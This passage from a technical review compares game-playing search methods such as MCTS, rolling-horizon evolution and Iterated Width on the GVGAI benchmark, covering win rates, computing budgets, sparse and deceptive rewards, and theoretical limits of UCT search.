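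Gaina and colleagues conclude that different games may need different settings. Their results support this for a few games, but less so on average. The 20 tuned agents, each playing the game it was tuned for, had an average win rate of 51.9%. The configuration tuned for *Sea Quest* had a win rate of 53.4% across all 20 games. It follows each 20-step sequence with a 40-step rollout, so it looks 60 steps ahead and can evaluate only about 16 sequences per move. Its win rate may be slightly inflated by luck because it was the best of the 20, but one good general configuration seems able to do about as well as 20 specialised ones.

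Tuning is also a form of learning across episodes, because it uses 7,500 plays of a game to choose 18 numbers that the agent keeps. GVGAI's planning track allows no such practice, so agents there have to rely on settings that worked in other games.

### Trees and sequences compared

Unlike MCTS, basic RHEA does not pool the results of simulations that begin with the same actions. If two sequences share their first nine actions, RHEA simulates those nine actions twice, and the result of one sequence has no effect on the fitness of the other. Liu and colleagues regard this repeated work as the main weakness of using sequences, though they suspect that tree statistics help little when there is time for only a few simulations.

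RHEA's advantage is that it keeps a good plan whole. If one sequence in 48 solves a puzzle, the agent plays that sequence's first action. MCTS averages the same success with the results of every other simulation that began with that action, and a few deaths among them can outweigh it. MCTS also doesn't record the random actions in a rollout, so if the success depended on them, it can't repeat them.

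Relying on the single best result is safe in a game without chance, because repeating the sequence always produces the same result. Basic RHEA simulates each sequence only once, so in a game with chance the best-scoring sequence may just be the luckiest. The 2017 results fit this explanation. With P = 20 and a ten-step horizon for both planners, RHEA won 31.5% of plays in the games without chance, compared with 22.2% for MCTS. In the games with chance, RHEA won 58.0% and MCTS won 60.7%.

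Gaina's thesis reports a similar difference between individual games. RHEA did much better in *Escape* and *Wait for Breakfast*, which require a precise series of moves, while MCTS did better in *Butterflies* and *Sea Quest*, where many objects move unpredictably. But in a comparison with larger budgets, MCTS also had the highest win rates in two games that involve no chance, *Missile Command* and *Plaque Attack*. Both have many enemies and frequent rewards.

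RHEA can also simulate the sequences of a generation in parallel, and it can handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle, without modification.

### Evolving a network instead of a sequence

Rolling-horizon NEAT is a relative of RHEA that evolves small neural networks. It is named after NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, an older method that evolves both a network's connections and their strengths. Each network takes a short description of the state, including the player's position and health and the distance and direction to the nearest object of each category, and outputs an action. To evaluate a network, the agent uses it to select actions in a 15-step simulation and scores the final state. When the budget runs out, the agent uses the best network to select its real move.

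Keeping the networks between moves roughly doubled the win rate. Perez-Liebana and colleagues raised it to 36.5% by also grouping similar networks and having them compete mainly within their group, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with the rest. This was still well below RHEA's 44.8% and MCTS's 42.7% with the same budget. But in *Crossfire* and *Camel Race*, where rewards are rare, the networks beat both MCTS and the best results then known for any version of RHEA. A network with a few connections can produce consistent behavior, such as heading for the nearest portal, while a random sequence of 15 actions will seldom keep going in one direction.

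A network of this kind is a policy, so unlike a stored sequence, it can produce sensible actions in situations other than the one it evolved in, including situations in a new episode. But Perez-Liebana and colleagues kept their networks only within an episode. Saving them for the next one would not solve the key-and-door level, because a 15-step simulation cannot reach the reward there either.

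## How results vary across unseen games

In these GVGAI experiments, win rates depended much more on the choice of games than on the choice between these planners. RHEA with a shift buffer and rollouts won 42.1% of its plays on 20 games, but only 26.0% on 100 games with the same settings and budget. MCTS fell from 41.3% to about 24%. In *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning*, Perez-Liebana and Gaina compare 14 agents, all versions of RHEA, MCTS or random search, on the 100 games, with 100 plays of each game. Twelve of the 14 won between 22.5% and 26.0%, and random search with ten-step sequences came third with 24.3%. The standard errors are about two points, so the order of these twelve means little.

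### Competition results

The agents that won GVGAI's contests were stronger than these, but in their survey of the framework, Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that even the best rarely won more than about 50% of their plays on a competition's games and had very low win rates in many of them. Variants of MCTS and RHEA, including many with published extensions, struggled to pass 25% over all the single-player games. These results are dated, since the survey's list of winners ends in 2018.

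An agent could win a contest without playing most of the games well. The organisers ranked the entries on each game, gave 25 points for first place, 18 for second and so on down to tenth, and added up the points. An agent that won a hard game one time in ten could take first place on it if no other agent ever won.

Results also changed from one set of games to the next. The sample MCTS agent came third in 2014 with a win rate of about 32%. Nelson notes that it came 31st in a 2015 contest, with a win rate of 12%, because the games had become harder and the other entries stronger. The ranking of the leading agents changed considerably on games designed to mislead them.

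*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost four million plays by 27 agents on 108 GVGAI games. Most combinations of agent and game have a win rate close to 0% or 100%, so an average win rate of 50% seldom means that an agent wins about half its plays of every game. In 26 of the games, two or more agents share the best result, often because several of them always win.

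The sample MCTS agent did best in games such as *Aliens*, a version of *Space Invaders* in which a shot can earn points within a few steps. It hardly ever won *Real Sokoban*, where the player has to push boxes into place in a workable order, or *Chip's Challenge*, another puzzle game. It also rarely won *Pac-Man*, an action game that offers plenty of small rewards but requires the player to clear a whole maze while avoiding ghosts.

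Results in the two-player track are similarly split between the methods. *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017) reports that MCTS won the overall championship and rolling-horizon evolution won the second of the year's two contests. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, tree search did better in cooperative games, while evolutionary agents did better in puzzles that require a particular sequence of moves.

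### Thirty times the computing budget

The win rates may be low because 40 ms per move is too short. Nelson set out to test this in 2016 because he worried that the contest might be too easy. The framework's forward model spent much of its time on bookkeeping, so better code might allow ten times as many simulations per move. If the sample MCTS agent lacked only simulations, it would soon win most of the games.

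Nelson ran the agent on all 62 games then public, with budgets that doubled from 1 to 1,024 iterations per move. He limited iterations instead of time because his cloud computers varied in speed. The agent played each game 50 times at budgets up to 64 iterations and 25 times at larger ones, with each play lasting at most 1,000 ticks. Everything else stayed the same, including the ten-step limit on simulations.

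The agent won about 22% of its plays at the contest's budget of about 30 iterations. Its win rate rose to about 26% at 256 iterations and then stopped rising, even at 1,024. Up to that point, each doubling of the budget raised the win rate by roughly the same amount, apart from a dip at eight iterations that Nelson could not fully explain.

Larger simulation budgets changed how the agent lost more than how often it won, because the extra simulations helped it survive longer. With large budgets, it won 26% of its plays, lost only 22% before time ran out, and lost the other 52% when time expired.

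How much credit the agent deserves for surviving depends on the game. One of Nelson's reviewers pointed out that surviving in *Pac-Man* is an achievement even if some dots remain, whereas in *Sokoban* a player can push the boxes into a hopeless position and still survive by waiting.

Only about a dozen of the 62 games account for most of the difference in results between small and large budgets. In more than half of the games, the agent rarely won at any budget, and in a few it mostly won even at small budgets. In *Intersection*, it won every play with only four iterations per move. *Seaquest* was one of the few games in which it kept improving as the budget grew.

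Nelson offers two possible explanations for the plateau. The first is the ten-step limit. In a game with five actions, a tree covering every sequence of four moves has 780 nodes below the root, so even 1,024 iterations build a tree only about four moves deep if they spread evenly. Random actions fill the remaining six steps, and nothing beyond the tenth step can affect the decision. The second is the agent's closed-loop tree, which can settle on wrong estimates in games with chance. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because Nelson varied only the number of iterations. But the closed-loop tree can't explain the failures in puzzles without chance, so the ten-step limit probably causes many of them.

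The limit is also consistent with the difference between surviving and winning. Avoiding an enemy often takes only a few well-timed steps, while winning may take a long series of actions that earn nothing until the end.

Longer simulations do not always improve results. In Perez-Liebana and Gaina's comparison, random search won 24.3% of games with sequences of 10 steps, 22.5% with 30 and 16.3% with 90. The budget was 900 forward-model calls per move, so the 90-step version could try only ten sequences.

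### Better use of the same 40 milliseconds

Soemers and colleagues kept the time limit and added eight enhancements to MCTS, including the tree reuse and second look at losing rollouts described earlier. Together, these raised the average win rate over 60 games from 31.0% to 48.4%. This is a much larger gain than Nelson got from thirty times the computing budget, although the two studies used different baselines and slightly different sets of games.

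The most effective single enhancement gave the agent something to aim for when the score did not change. If a simulation ends with the same score it started with, the agent computes a bonus

Σ wᵢ (d₀(i) − d_T(i))

where d₀(i) is the player's distance to the nearest object of type i at the start of the simulation, d_T(i) is that distance at the end, and wᵢ is a weight for the type. The agent uses a pathfinding algorithm to measure distances around walls. It then scales the bonus to lie between 0 and 0.5.

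The weights start out positive, so the bonus initially rewards the agent for approaching any type of object. They are highest for collectable items and portals (1) and lowest for other characters (0.1). When a simulated collision with an object coincides with a change of score, the agent moves that type's weight towards the average change it has seen. On the key-and-door level, the bonus would give a higher value to a simulation in which the agent approaches the key than to one in which it walks in a circle.

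This bonus raised an MCTS agent's win rate from 30.0% to 36.1%, but the gain was very uneven across games. On a set of ten games that includes *Camel Race*, *Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*, the win rate rose from 33.1% to 52.3%. On a set consisting mostly of puzzles, it went from 21.2% to 19.1%, a difference that could be chance. The bonus may help less in puzzles because reaching an interesting object is often the easy part of solving them.

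Another enhancement tests whether a game is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same state. It had no significant effect by itself, but adding it to the other seven enhancements raised the agent's win rate from 41.6% to 48.4%. At the start of a game, the agent runs five random action sequences three times each. If any sequence leads to different states, or if the game contains other characters, the agent treats the game as involving chance. Otherwise it treats the game as deterministic. It can then rely on a single good simulation, so it values each branch at a quarter of its best result plus three quarters of its average. It also stops discounting results kept from earlier moves.

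Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the vast majority of modifications helped only in some games or with some settings. They describe one agent that searched deeper by making each decision cover several moves. It beat ordinary MCTS on small levels but lost to it on larger ones. Rewarding exploration as well as score did better, raising the win rate from 32.2% to 42.4% on the games tested.

### Iterated Width

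MCTS can waste many of its simulations on walking back and forth. Iterated Width avoids this by discarding any simulated state that contains nothing new. Geffner and Geffner applied the method to GVGAI in 2015.

The algorithm describes a state as a list of simple facts, such as "an object of type 4 is on this cell". The novelty measure of a state is the size of the smallest group of facts that are all true in it but have never been true together earlier in the search, so a lower number means a newer state. If the player stands on a cell that no simulation has reached before, the measure is 1 because that single fact is new. If every fact has appeared before but some pair of them has not appeared together, the measure is 2.

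IW(1) is a breadth-first search, so it tries all single actions, then all pairs of actions, and so on. It drops every state with a novelty measure above 1. IW(2) also keeps states in which only a pair of facts is new.

IW(1) can need far fewer forward-model calls than ordinary breadth-first search. With five actions, breadth-first search needs 780 calls to cover every sequence of four moves, so with a budget of 480 it can only complete the sequences of up to three moves. When the player is on open ground and nothing else moves, many sequences lead to the same cell. IW(1) continues from each cell only once, so it can reach every cell within seven steps using 425 calls.

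IW(1) gets much further in a narrow passage. Suppose the pits on the key-and-door level leave a path only one cell wide, and the player changes type when it picks up the key, as in Schaul's *Zelda*. Every cell then counts as new again for a player with the key, so IW(1) can continue past the key and even retrace its steps. It would reach the door, 22 moves away, in fewer than 300 calls, within the first move's budget. It would not need a value function or luck, because the search does not repeat itself.

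IW(1) can fail when the player has to go back over cells the search has already visited. In *Sokoban*, a player may have to push a box and then walk round to its other side. If the walk crosses only visited cells, it produces no new single fact, so IW(1) drops it. IW(2) keeps it because the combination of the player's position and the box's position is new. IW(2) takes much more computation, though, because a level with 100 cells has only 100 possible facts about the player's position but about 10,000 combinations of player and box positions.

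Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that IW(1) did better than MCTS in many games, except puzzles, where IW(2) did better. Soemers and colleagues measured the following win rates, in percent, on six sets of ten games. YBCriber, which won one of the 2015 contests, is an agent based on Iterated Width with several additions.

| Game set | Baseline MCTS | MCTS with all eight enhancements | IW(1) | YBCriber |
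|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 68.8 |
| 2 | 33.5 | 59.3 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 (mostly puzzles) | 23.0 | 28.7 | 17.8 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 48.1 | 30.6 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 42.6 |
| 6 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 32.8 | 54.4 |
| All 60 games | 31.0 | 48.4 | 33.6 | 52.4 |

IW(1) has only a small lead over MCTS on average, because its large losses on the third and fifth sets offset its large gains on the first two. The fifth set includes *Solarfox*, *Defender* and *Chopper*, so IW(1) has difficulty with some action games as well as with puzzles. YBCriber leads on most sets, but even with its additions it won only about 40% of its plays on the puzzle set.

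### YOLOBOT

If different methods suit different games, an agent could include several and choose between them. YOLOBOT, the most successful GVGAI agent, does this, and it won four of the eight single-player contests in the survey's list. Joppen, Moneke and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search*, describe it as combining MCTS with conventional heuristic search and choosing a strategy based on what it observes of the game.

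In a deterministic game, YOLOBOT uses best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks most promising under a scoring rule. It looks for a complete winning sequence of moves and then plays that sequence exactly. While searching, it does nothing in the real game and carries the unfinished search over from one tick to the next. Waiting for 100 ticks uses a twentieth of the longest possible episode and gives it four seconds to search, enough for about 48,000 forward-model calls at GVGAI's average speed. Nelson's agent had a larger budget than usual for every move, but it never looked more than ten steps ahead and started a new search each time.

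YOLOBOT switches from this search to an enhanced MCTS if it runs out of time or discovers that the game involves chance. During play, the agent builds a knowledge base of what objects do and how they move. It uses this to decide which actions to simulate first and to make its rollouts less random. Like the agent with eight enhancements, it rechecks losing simulations. It also drops actions that lead to a loss or have the same effect as doing nothing.

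According to Perez-Liebana and Gaina, YOLOBOT won between 41.6% and 63.8% of its plays, depending on the set of games. It does well in puzzles with a short or moderately long solution, and it beat the other approaches in games with chance. But its stored plans depend on an accurate forward model, and it did badly when researchers added noise.

Return42, another contest winner, also distinguished deterministic games, where it used pathfinding to reach interesting objects, from stochastic ones, where it used random walks. This distinction is useful because an agent can tell which kind of game it is playing in a fraction of a second by repeating some actions. Finer distinctions have proved much harder to use.

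### Predicting which agent will do best

Several research teams have tried to choose an agent from a description of the game. The survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues describes one study in which classifiers trained on game features picked an agent from a portfolio and won more often than any single agent in it. Another study sorted games into four groups by the types of object they contain. The groups seemed mainly to reflect how difficult the games were, which is little help in choosing an agent. The survey concludes that neither the classifications nor the agents were strong enough.

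In *MCTS/EA Hybrid GVGAI Players and Game Difficulty Estimation*, Horn, Volz and colleagues combined MCTS with evolution because each might compensate for the other's weaknesses. Adding rollouts to RHEA helped in many games, but their other combinations did worse than the sample agents. They suggested turning individual enhancements on and off to suit the game.

An agent could also monitor its own search for signs that it is likely to lose. Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe models that predict a win or a loss from measurements such as the current score, the number of simulated wins and how soon the search settles on an action. They trained these models on 80 games and tested them on 20 others. They scored the predictions by F1, which is 1 if a model predicts every win and never mistakes a loss for a win, and falls towards 0 as it makes more errors.

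In the middle of a game, the best model had an average F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for a simple rule that predicts a win if the score has gone up more often than down. Early in the game, when switching agents would be most useful, the simple rule did better, with 0.42 against the model's 0.29. Even an accurate prediction of defeat would not show which other agent to use. The researchers left the switching agent for later work.

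Recent work has much more data, mostly from board games. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (Soemers, Bams and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 versions of MCTS and a random player on 1,494 games from the large Ludii library. The versions combined four selection rules, three exploration constants and five kinds of rollout. There were far too many pairings to test them all, and the 268,386 plays cover only about a tenth of those planned.

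The researchers then trained models to predict the result when two versions of MCTS play each other in a two-player game the model had not seen. Results ran from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The best model's predictions were off by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.59 for always guessing the average result. Its most useful input was the advantage one side has when both players move at random. This helps predict who will win, but not which version of MCTS suits the game.

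According to the model, agents with very short rollouts, of zero or four moves, also do badly regardless of the game. This probably doesn't apply to GVGAI, because GVGAI supplies a running score, while the Ludii agents could not score an unfinished game. OLETS also won a GVGAI contest without any rollouts.

In a 2025–2026 master's thesis, *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches*, Savary–Kerneïs tested more kinds of variant on Ludii's deterministic two-player games. In one experiment, each variant differed from standard UCT in a single component and played 100 games against it. The best model accounted for 67% of the variation in the results, but 43% when several components changed at once. Some of this accuracy may come from variants that are weak or strong in every game, since the model's input also included which variant was playing.

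The errors were still too large for choosing between variants of similar strength. More training data brought little further improvement, and Savary–Kerneïs concludes that the main problem is how the games are described. Features such as the size and shape of the board don't capture enough of what makes a game hard to search.

In a further test, a classifier picked the single best agent for a game only 28% of the time. Stephenson and colleagues, whose data the thesis used, describe the agents as 29 versions of alpha-beta search, an older method for board games, although the thesis treats this as another result about MCTS variants. The figure is better read as evidence that choosing a search agent from a game's description is hard in general. A GVGAI agent would have even less information, because it can't read the rules.

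Stephenson and colleagues test agents by running them instead of predicting how well they will do. Their method estimates a range of plausible win rates for each agent in each game, then runs the play whose result could matter most. Suppose agent A has won 60% of its plays of a game, and agent B has won 50% but might have a true win rate of 85%. Choosing A could mean a win rate 25 percentage points lower than B's, so the method runs B again unless another choice is more uncertain. In tests on recorded results from GVGAI and Ludii, this method found good agents with fewer plays than earlier methods.

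Savary–Kerneïs used a model's predictions as a weak starting guess for the same method. The guess helped when there had been few plays, and real results could quickly correct it if it was wrong. Both approaches require repeated plays of the same game, so they carry something from one episode to the next, even if only the name of the agent to use.

### Learning that the rules allowed

Entrants in the planning track could train their agents on public games before the contest. Perez-Liebana and colleagues say this made long-term learning possible, but as far as they knew, the best planning agents had not used it. YOLOBOT and the enhanced MCTS agent add to their knowledge bases during play. The closest to an exception was the two-player champion, which had two parameters tuned in advance.

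The survey cites Go as an example of what planning and learning can achieve together, but a Go program can practise on the game it will later play. An entrant in GVGAI's planning track would have had to learn something from the public games that still held in ten unfamiliar ones, where even "type 4" could mean something different.

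## Why a short lookahead misses distant and misleading rewards

A choice of five actions at each of ten steps gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences. GVGAI's sample MCTS agent runs about 30 simulations per move, so it tries about one sequence in 325,000. Many of the sequences are interchangeable, since ten steps on open ground can end on at most 221 different cells. But each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five, and a planner that simulates random actions can find a good one only by chance.

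On the key-and-door level, the door is 22 moves from the start. Suppose the key lies four cells right and four down from the start, the door lies seven right and seven down from the key, and no pits are in the way. Then 240,240 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ possible 22-move sequences win, so a random sequence has about a one in ten billion chance of winning. A planner with its horizon raised to 22 can run only 21 simulations per move, so its chance of finding a win from the starting cell is about two in a billion.

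### The cost of depth

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows how much simulation is enough to choose near-optimal actions in any task with states, actions, chance and rewards. Its planner tries each of the k actions C times from the current state, then does the same from every state it reaches, to a depth of H steps. It gives the last states a value of zero and works back to the current state. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of the C states that followed it, and the value of a state is that of its best action.

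In the proof, C and H depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. The planner needs only the average value of the states that can follow an action, and a small sample estimates that average well even though it may miss many of those states.

The running time grows exponentially with depth, as (kC)^H. With five actions and C = 3, two levels take 240 forward-model calls and three levels take 3,615, so a GVGAI budget of 480 calls is enough for only two. The proof requires far larger values of C and H. For five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formulas give a depth of 248 and a running time with almost 4,000 digits.

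Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator will, in some tasks, need a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with depth. One such task is a tree with two actions at every step and a single reward behind one randomly chosen leaf at depth H. Every other path gives zero, so a failed simulation rules out only one leaf, and the planner needs on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward.

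The key-and-door level is much easier to search than this tree, because different routes lead back to the same cells. A level with 100 cells has at most 200 states, since the player can be in each cell with or without the key. A planner that merged duplicate states at each depth would need at most 22,000 calls to search 22 steps ahead. Iterated Width gets its advantage from a stricter version of the same idea. Basic MCTS and RHEA don't merge states. Merging also helps less when other objects move, since ten wandering monsters can multiply the number of states by up to 10²⁰.

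### Longer horizons when rewards are rare

In *Tackling Sparse Rewards in Real-Time Games with Statistical Forward Planning Methods* (2019), Gaina, Lucas and Pérez-Liébana tested whether looking further ahead helps. They divided 20 GVGAI games into six with sparse rewards, where the score hardly changes before the end, and 14 with dense rewards. They lengthened the simulations of MCTS and RHEA from 14 steps to as many as 200, and raised the budget to keep the number of simulations about the same. These are the average win rates, in percent.

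| | 14 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS, sparse rewards | 6.9 | 14.3 | 22.4 | 31.0 |
| MCTS, dense rewards | 54.8 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| RHEA, sparse rewards | 25.6 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| RHEA, dense rewards | 58.0 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 |

The longer simulations helped in the games with sparse rewards and barely changed the average in the others. But 200-step simulations took 12,000 calls per move, about 25 times as many as GVGAI's 40 ms limit allows, and both planners still failed to win most of the sparse games. In *Chopper*, MCTS's win rate fell from 100% to 4%. A player who acts at random for 200 steps will probably die whatever the first move was, so the result is of little use in judging that move.

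The second experiment kept the budget at 1,000 calls and let the agent adjust its horizon. Every 15 ticks, the agent computed the standard deviation of its simulated scores. It lengthened its simulations by five steps if the scores were nearly all the same and shortened them by five if the scores varied a lot.

This helped MCTS, whose overall win rate rose from 40.4% to 44.0%. In the sparse games it rose from 6.9% to 19.7%, with the largest gains in *Wait for Breakfast* (4% to 42%) and *Escape* (0% to 29%). RHEA, by contrast, fell from 48.3% to 21.0%. Gaina and colleagues blame the shift buffer, which copes badly when the length of the sequences changes. Without the buffer, adaptive RHEA won 39.6%, still below the version with a fixed horizon. The rule also shortens sequences in games with frequent rewards, where RHEA tends to do worse with short ones. (The paper's text and table disagree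 on whether RHEA also got worse in the sparse games.)

On the key-and-door level, if no simulation fell into a pit, the scores would be flat and the adaptive rule would, as intended, lengthen the horizon from 14 steps to 24 within 30 ticks. The 1,000 calls would then allow 41 random simulations, which would still almost never reach the key and then the door.

### Actions that last several steps

A planner can also look further ahead by using macro-actions, which repeat one action for several steps and so require fewer decisions. With five available actions, holding each one for five steps reduces the number of possible 20-step sequences from about 95 trillion to 625.

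Macro-actions did well in the Physical Travelling Salesman Problem, a game in which a ship must visit waypoints in a maze. *Solving the Physical Travelling Salesman Problem* describes the program that won both of the game's 2012 competitions. It used MCTS with repeated actions to steer the ship. One tick of thrust hardly moves a ship with inertia, so holding the engine on for several ticks loses little. The program also worked out the order of the waypoints separately, so the tree search did not have to solve the longest-range part of the problem.

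According to Gaina and colleagues, repeating actions failed in some games because it made control too coarse. These games had friction and inertia, which Perez-Liebana, Stephenson and colleagues (2017) added to GVGAI in *Introducing real world physics and macro-actions to general video game ai*. On the key-and-door level, a player who can turn only at every fifth cell may be unable to avoid the pits or stop in line with the key.

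An option is a more flexible macro-action with its own goal and stopping condition, such as "walk towards the nearest portal until you reach it". On the key-and-door level, two well-chosen options would be enough to win. But someone has to supply options that suit the game, and each one uses forward-model calls while it runs. The GVGAI agent that searched over multi-move decisions benefited from them only on small levels.

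### Rewards that lead the wrong way

In the games discussed so far, the planner lacks reward to follow. Other games have plenty of reward nearby, but following it is a mistake. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of small VGDL games with such traps and distinguishes three types.

- A greed trap offers a small reward that rules out a larger one. In *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns only 1. But a player who rescues all three hostages can then defeat an enemy worth 14 points, while a player who kills them goes on to lose.
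- A smoothness trap surrounds the best result with bad ones. In *DeceptiZelda*, a safe path leads to a low-value exit, and a corridor of enemies leads to a much better one. Most simulations that enter the corridor end in death, so MCTS soon spends its simulations elsewhere.
- A generality trap breaks a rule that has held up to then. In *WaferThinMints*, every item the player eats earns a point, except that the tenth is fatal.

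Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents from the GVGAI competitions ten times on each of 11 levels, including one from the existing game *Butterflies*. For each level they set a target that a player could reach only by avoiding its trap. The agents reached the target in 14 of 360 plays of *SisterSaviour*, and in 4 plays of one *DeceptiZelda* level and 13 of the other, also out of 360 each. No agent reached the target on every level.

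The simplest level of *WaferThinMints* caused much less trouble, with 235 successes. A planner that simulates afresh at every move has no general rule about food to unlearn, and can find out that the tenth item is fatal as soon as its simulations reach that item. The agents bladerunner and AtheneAI did reasonably well elsewhere but never succeeded there. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these agents build general rules about objects as they play, in which case stored knowledge harmed them in a game they could have handled by simulation alone.

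Adding an exit to *WaferThinMints* reduced successes from 235 to 48, because most agents left and won without eating all nine safe items. It's debatable whether leaving early is a failure. GVGAI agents usually give a huge bonus for winning, so an agent that leaves early is pursuing the goal its programmer set. Some of the targets therefore test how an agent scores states as much as how far it looks ahead.

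The agents' rankings changed greatly from game to game. IceLab, which had never placed above tenth in an official GVGAI ranking, came first overall. In the first level of *DeceptiCoins*, the player chooses between two paths with different numbers of coins, and IceLab reached the target in all ten plays. It did so only twice on the second level, which adds enemies. In *Butterflies*, a player can score more by letting new butterflies hatch before catching the last ones. IceLab succeeded twice in this game, while a simple greedy search that came 33rd overall succeeded nine times.

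Part of the reshuffle comes from the ranking rule, which counts the levels on which an agent reached the target at least once. Under this rule, MH2015 came third with 31 successes in 110 plays, while YOLOBOT, the most successful agent in GVGAI's own contests, came fourth with 55.

Looking further ahead helps with some of these traps. When Gaina and colleagues tested agents on five of the games, RHEA with an adaptive horizon won 56% of its plays of *DeceptiCoins*, about 40 percentage points more than with a fixed horizon. In *SisterSaviour*, the versions of MCTS and RHEA won about 3% of their plays overall, and the best, MCTS with 100-step simulations, won 10%.

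### A reward within reach that UCT does not find

UCT can take an extremely long time to find the best result, even when that result lies within the horizon and the planner has plenty of time. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with an example now known as the D-chain.

The player chooses up to D times whether to continue or leave. With D = 10, leaving at once earns 0.9, leaving after one step earns 0.8, and so on down to 0 for leaving after nine steps. Continuing all ten times earns 1. The game has no randomness and no opponent.

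Until a simulation reaches the end of the chain, continuing has never earned more than 0.8, so leaving at once, which earns 0.9, looks better by at least 0.1. After one step, leaving earns 0.8 and continuing has earned at most 0.7, and the same gap of 1/D recurs at each later step. A simulation finds the reward of 1 only if it continues D times in a row, and each time the exploration bonus has to make up for the gap.

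Let m_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times. At step d, the bonus for continuing has to be at least 1/D. With the standard UCT formula and c = √2, this means

√( 2 ln m_(d−1) / m_d ) ≥ 1/D, or m_(d−1) ≥ exp( m_d / 2D² )

So the visits needed at each step grow exponentially with the visits needed at the next. Coquelin and Munos concluded that the total number of visits needed is D − 1 nested exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)).

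In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) found an oversight in this proof. Near the end of the chain, m_d is tiny, so exp(m_d / 2D²) is barely more than 1 and the numbers never start to grow. They repaired the proof by observing that continuing always looks worse than leaving, so it gets at most half the visits, and the count at least doubles with each step back towards the start. Once the count reaches 4D³, the exponential bound takes over from the doubling. The corrected stack has D − 3 log₂ D − 3 exponentials, rounded down.

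For D = 16 this leaves one exponential, and UCT needs at least e³², or about 79 trillion, simulations. Choosing at random would find the reward after about 65,536 attempts on average. For D = 20 there are four exponentials, and the minimum is far too large to write out. For D = 10 only the doubling applies, without any exponentials, so the minimum is 512 simulations, which is still 17 times what the sample GVGAI agent can run.

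Orseau and Munos proved a similar bound for the selection rule of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and its successors. These programs multiply the exploration bonus for each action by a probability from a trained policy network. If the network gives both actions the same probability, the number of simulations is at least

2^(2^(D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)))

with the inner exponent rounded down and c standing for the exploration constant times that probability. For D = 20 and c = 2, this is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper's own worked example gives a larger number, which does not follow from the formula.) A network that had learned to favour continuing would need far fewer simulations, so the result describes what the search does without useful guidance.

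Simple changes to the planner can also reduce the number of simulations needed. Orseau and Munos note that the bounds don't apply to a planner that never visits the same final state twice. On the plain D-chain, such a planner would try each exit once and then reach the end, after D + 1 simulations. Coquelin and Munos proposed a larger exploration bonus near the root, which replaces the stack of exponentials with ordinary exponential growth. But the search then samples almost evenly for a long time, even when one branch is clearly better.

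Few ordinary tasks resemble the D-chain, where every step of the right path offers a tempting exit, each slightly worse than the one before. Milder versions are common, since any investment lowers the score before it raises it. In *Invest*, one of the deceptive games, the player gives up 3 points and gets 8 back at a random later time. The D-chain is mainly useful as a warning about the UCT guarantee, because a search that is certain to find the best action eventually may never find it in practice.

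### Traps in chess

Two-player games have a more natural counterpart to the D-chain. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position in which the player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win in k moves. Such traps are less likely in Go, where the outcome depends on territory across the whole board, than in chess, where it depends on the king and a game can end abruptly.

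Ramanujan and colleagues took 200 grandmaster games and checked the position in each after 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately. In about 12% of these positions, the next player could fall into a trap of level 5 or less with at least one of the available moves. They then compared UCT with minimax, the traditional chess search method, which tries every move and reply to a fixed depth and assumes that each side plays its best. Minimax is certain to find a level-k trap with a search of depth k + 1, so they let UCT examine as many positions as that search examines.

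In the examples from Ramanujan and colleagues, UCT should have rated the fatal move at −1, a certain loss. With a level-1 trap, it rated that move at −0.25 and its top-ranked move at −0.08, a large enough gap to avoid the mistake. With a level-5 trap, the ratings were nearly equal, at −0.066 and −0.056. When the researchers started UCT inside the level-5 trap and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it still rated the position above −0.15. It spent nearly 70% of its time searching deeper than the forced win.

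The cause is again the averaging. A forced win may depend on one precise reply among 30, and until UCT has worked out every step of it, the other replies dominate the average. Correcting an average also takes time. In a companion paper, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, give a formula for the delay. If a node has an average of v after n visits, and every later result is a perfect 1, the average reaches a target t after another

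n (t − v) / (1 − t)

visits. A node with an average of 0.2 after 1,000 visits needs 1,667 perfect results in a row to reach 0.7.

In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson found the same weakness in a small board game. They set up a position in which each side has a tempting move that a single reply refutes. With six other pawns per side, MCTS still chose a wrong move in nearly all of 1,000 trials after examining 50 million nodes. With one other pawn per side, it chose correctly every time after 500,000 nodes. The refutation was equally simple in both cases, but the extra pawns gave MCTS more irrelevant moves to average over.

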